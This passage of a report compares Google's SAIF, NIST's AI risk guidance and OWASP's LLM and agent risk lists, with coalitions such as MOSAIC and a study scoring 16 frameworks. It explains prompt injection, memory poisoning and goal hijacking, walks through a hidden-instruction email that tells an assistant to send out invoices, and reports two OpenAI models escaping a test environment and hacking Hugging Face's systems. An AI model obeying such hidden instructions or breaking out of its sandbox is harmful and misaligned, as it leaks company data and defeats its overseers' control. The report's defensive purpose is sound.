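By September the government's role looked doubtful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explained that they had first wanted federal oversight, but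 a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Such a body would keep the industry control that FARO's critics disliked, without the veto meant to limit it.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 organisations, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Muncaster found no clear reason for their absence. Microsoft and Cisco, which also belong to CoSAI, did join. CoSAI mainly writes guidance, whereas the alliance plans to build open-source security tools, especially for agents, and to find and fix vulnerabilities in AI products. The alliance also argues for keeping capable open models available to defenders, at a time when the US government was considering restrictions on some of them.

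The launch came days after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major frontier developers needed to take part. He also wanted the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent goes beyond what it was supposed to do. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, suspected that many of the new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments passed laws. He wasn't sure the efforts would be enough.

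Strand offered no evidence about motives, but his suspicion fits the proposals of 2026, in which the largest developers tried to shape their own oversight. Kirkwood's demand is harder for any coalition to meet, because members can agree among themselves who pays when an agent causes damage, but a victim with no contract with any of them would still need a court or a law to collect.

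## How SAIF compares with the NIST and OWASP guidance

A company that finds SAIF too general, or doesn't trust vendors to write the rules, can use guidance from two better-known publishers. NIST, a US government agency, advises organisations on managing AI risks in general. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the most common problems in AI applications.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

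NIST built its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) around four functions. Govern means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for AI risk. Map means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those risks and tracking them. Manage means prioritizing the risks, addressing them and responding when something fails.

NIST's AI RMF covers much more than attacks. It counts a hiring tool that rejects qualified women as a risk even if nobody has tampered with the tool, but SAIF's risk map has no entry for that risk.

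In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies the four functions to twelve risks. One is information security, which includes prompt injection and data poisoning. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) reviewed the profile along with other frameworks and noted that NIST calls for adversarial testing, policies on human oversight and checks on outside suppliers, but leaves the engineering to the company. For example, the profile doesn't explain how to detect tampering with an agent's memory.

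NIST has been working on more specific guidance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (de Witt, 2025) lists a February 2026 initiative on standards for agents and a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. NIST calls this project COSAiS, which is easy to confuse with CoSAI.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM Applications, meaning applications built on large language models, in 2023. The third edition came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

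1. Prompt injection.
2. Sensitive information disclosure.
3. Excessive agency: the application can do more than it needs to, or acts without enough oversight.
4. Supply chain risks, such as a tampered model from an outside source.
5. Data and model poisoning.
6. Unbounded consumption: someone runs up huge computing costs or overloads the service.
7. Misinformation.
8. Hidden context exposure: an attacker gets the model to reveal instructions or other text that users should not see.
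9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the databases that many applications search for relevant text.
10. Improper output handling: other software acts on the model's output without checking it.

Hundreds of experts contributed to the list, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains it, also tested their opinions against thousands of real incidents. The two did not always match. Prompt injection ranked first again despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity supports the project, said that expert opinion and the incident record matched most clearly on excessive agency.

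OWASP dropped model theft from the 2025 edition of its risk list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, but Google still includes it on its risk map. Dropping it makes sense for a developer who rents a model and has no weights that could be stolen, but a company that trains its own models needs the entry. OWASP also lists misinformation, which CoSAI's charter excludes.

In December 2025 OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It covers risks that arise when a model can act, such as an attacker replacing an agent's goal or misusing its tools. Some entries cover groups of agents, in which one compromised agent can mislead the rest. Another entry is memory poisoning, in which an agent saves false information that changes its behaviour much later. Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack on Google's Gemini in which hidden prompts altered what the assistant had stored.

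OWASP also has ties to vendors. F5 and WitnessAI became gold sponsors of its GenAI project in September 2026, and Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Google sells security products too, but it also makes some of the models that customers are trying to secure.

### The three side by side

| | SAIF | NIST AI RMF and generative AI profile | OWASP lists |
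|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Google; CoSAI maintains its own risk map based on Google's | US government agency | Non-profit with volunteer contributors and vendor sponsors |
| Purpose | Protect AI systems from attack | Manage AI risks of all kinds | Rank the most serious risks and suggest remedies |
| Scope | Data, infrastructure, models, applications and agents | The whole life of an AI system, including its effects on people | Applications built on language models; agents in a separate list |
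| Level of detail | Named risks and controls, with few standards for how well they must work | Tasks for the organisation, with little engineering | Attack scenarios and remedies for each risk |
| Intended user | Organisations that train models or build products on them | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Developers, software architects and security teams |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but some laws and official guidance refer to it | Voluntary |

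A company can use SAIF, the NIST guidance and the OWASP guidance together. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), for example, maps its risks to NIST's guidance.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) proposes using some agents to watch over others, and draws on SAIF, NIST and OWASP. Gosmar and Dahl matched the parts of their design to NIST's four functions and cited OWASP for the top-ranked risk. They credited SAIF with general principles such as strong access controls and continuous monitoring. That description fits SAIF's six elements from 2023 better than its risk map, which had been public for almost a year by then.

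### One malicious email under each set of guidance

Suppose a company gives its staff the email assistant from the earlier example, and a stranger's message contains hidden instructions to send out recent invoices.

If the company follows NIST's framework, it takes most of its precautions before the email arrives. Under the Govern function, it makes someone responsible for the assistant, decides when a person must check the assistant's actions, and vets the supplier. Under Map, staff record that the assistant reads messages from strangers and can send email, a combination that makes prompt injection dangerous. Under Measure, a red team sends the assistant emails with hidden commands and counts how many succeed. Under Manage, the company decides whether to accept the remaining risk, restrict the assistant or withdraw it, and prepares for a leak.

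The company could conclude from this that the assistant should not send mail at all. If it keeps that feature, the four functions don't include instructions for blocking the attack. NIST's separate 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI is more helpful. It includes spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Nguyen and colleagues report that one version cut the attack's success rate from over 50% to below 2% in Microsoft's experiments.

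In OWASP's terms, the hidden text is prompt injection, and the assistant's freedom to email invoices to strangers is excessive agency. OWASP's guidance on agents recommends a checkpoint between the model and its tools that examines each action before it happens, and temporary credentials that give the assistant access only while a task requires it. If the checkpoint blocks attachments to unknown addresses, the invoices stay inside the company even though the hidden text has fooled the assistant. Wilson recommends designing on the assumption that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled".

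Under SAIF, the company filters inputs and outputs and ensures that the model has been trained and tested against hostile prompts. Google also holds the model's developer responsible, so a company that bought its model knows to ask the supplier what it has done. Under Google's guidance on agents, a request for a summary should not permit the assistant to send anything, and the user must approve the forwarding. Google's 2025 paper on agent security, by Díaz, Kern and Olive, adds a rule-based check outside the model, much like OWASP's checkpoint.

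Nguyen and colleagues describe a weakness in the approval step. If an assistant asks for permission too often, people stop reading the requests and click yes. OWASP's agent list has an entry on people approving harmful actions because an agent presents them confidently.

None of the three publishers sets a maximum share of malicious emails that may succeed. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) observed more generally that industry and regulatory frameworks list risks without evaluating concrete defences. They examined 50 defences and found that researchers tested defences on live commercial services less than half as often as attacks. A publisher that wanted to set a maximum success rate for prompt injection would therefore have little evidence from real products to base it on.

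### Voluntary guidance with different legal weight

The company in the example could ignore SAIF, the AI RMF and the OWASP lists without breaking any of their publishers' rules. SAIF's lack of penalties is therefore a weakness, but the other two share it, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

NIST's AI RMF differs in that governments and regulators have built on it. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense published a guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI, from purchase to disposal. Nguyen and colleagues report that the department based it partly on the AI RMF. The department also used older NIST guidance for ordinary computer systems and a catalogue of controls for national security systems.

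In December 2023, the US association of state insurance commissioners issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It allows insurers to base their AI programmes on a framework from an official standards organisation and gives NIST's AI RMF as an example. Many states have since adopted the bulletin.

Texas has gone further by writing NIST's guidance into a statute, though following the guidance remains voluntary. Under the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

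Texas law names NIST's profile, but SAIF and CoSAI's guidance have no well-known equivalent of that legal recognition. A company could argue in Texas that SAIF counts as another recognised framework, but it would have to persuade a court. SAIF would also be an awkward fit, because the law prohibits things like intentional discrimination, which a security framework doesn't cover.

Researchers also tend to choose NIST as the reference point. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on who should be held responsible for harm caused by language models. It compares them with the EU AI Act, NIST's AI RMF and its profile, and an international standard on managing AI, and uses OWASP's LLM list for cybersecurity.

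OWASP may gain legal influence through another of its projects. *AI Exchange* credits the OWASP project of the same name with shaping ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The project's founder, Rob van der Veer, co-edits the EU standard.

### A study that scored 16 frameworks

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 frameworks by scoring them against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share information and hand each other tasks. For each threat, a framework got 1 point for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. They counted a threat as covered if the framework scored at least 2.

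Three of the results bear on SAIF, but the names in the study are misleading:

| Name in the study | What Nguyen and colleagues scored | Threats covered |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five OWASP documents, including the agent list | 65.3% |
| NIST AI RMF | The AI RMF together with NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks | 48.7% |
| Google SecAI | Google's 2025 paper on agent security | 44.0% |

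"Google SecAI" refers to the paper by Díaz, Kern and Olive, not to SAIF. Google repeated the paper's three principles for agents when it launched SAIF 2.0, so the score is some evidence about Google's thinking on agents, but not about SAIF's risk map or controls. The NIST score is probably higher than the AI RMF alone would have earned, because the direct remedies that Nguyen and colleagues describe come from the taxonomy. They scored the generative AI profile separately, and it fell in the lowest group.

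The percentages also overstate how complete the guidance is. OWASP ranked first with 65.3%, but most of that score came from moderate or indirect guidance, and it offered a direct and specific remedy for only 28 of the 193 threats. NIST and Google differ by only nine threats, so a slightly stricter or more lenient scorer could have closed the gap.

The way the researchers chose the threats is a bigger problem. They used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidates from a long description of multi-agent systems, then had one certified specialist check whether these were plausible and distinct. They acknowledge that the threats are possible attacks that may never have been carried out. In their description of the method, they do not mention a second person checking the scores, a safeguard that Wang and colleagues used in their study of the White House commitments.

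Every threat counts equally toward the total, however likely or harmful it is. Only seven of the 193 threats are in the injection category, compared with 34 in the category for unpredictable model behaviour. A framework that handled prompt injection, OWASP's top risk, extremely well would therefore add very little to its total.

The abstract also contradicts the results. It states that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, but OWASP's guidance covers 65.3% of all the threats, which would be impossible if it covered half or less of every category. OWASP's average score was above 2 in some categories, including memory poisoning, which is possible only if it covered most of the threats there. Nguyen and colleagues may have meant that no category had a high average score across all 16 frameworks.

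OWASP's lead is still plausible because OWASP, unlike NIST, wrote its documents specifically for agents. The study doesn't show whether SAIF is better or worse than the AI RMF, because it didn't score either one separately.

### MOSAIC

A security team that follows several publishers has to reconcile their terms and lists of controls. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. He made the comment in SANS's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), about a group formed on 21 April 2026.

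MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) has eight founding members, including the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, NIST and the two OWASP projects. They decided to coordinate through a shared GitHub repository but remain fully independent, so no member has to change its guidance to match another's.

Van der Veer, who led the founding meeting, had modest expectations. His email to OWASP's board, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (van der Veer, 2026), described the worst outcome as a map of existing efforts with a few issues, such as terminology, to agree on. The best would be a busy platform through which many organisations reached "one voice". The organisations trying to end the fragmentation were also competing a little over who would host the work. Van der Veer asked the board to speed up the new repository because he didn't want other members to start their own, and called this "OWASP's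 window of opportunity".

MOSAIC has produced little so far. At MOSAIC's launch, the AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy, available in a test version, that links terms and controls across standards. It could help a company see whether controls in two frameworks do the same job. According to MOSAIC's *Roadmap*, members were also working on common definitions and had chosen agent identity as their first joint topic, with NIST leading. They planned to finish a charter by 1 August 2026. In June, OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository had no releases, and the group does not appear to have published the charter or the definitions since.

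The choice of agent identity makes sense because members were already writing about it separately. CoSAI published its own paper on it in the month MOSAIC formed. Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* counted seven initiatives working independently on agent security by August 2026 and found no visible coordination between most of them. Zenity sells security for agents and supports one of the OWASP projects, so it has a stake in which guidance prevails.

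Google's work enters MOSAIC through CoSAI's version of the risk map, though Google itself is not a founding member. If MOSAIC's members agree on common terms, CoSAI can revise its version to match, but Google would have to decide separately whether to change SAIF.
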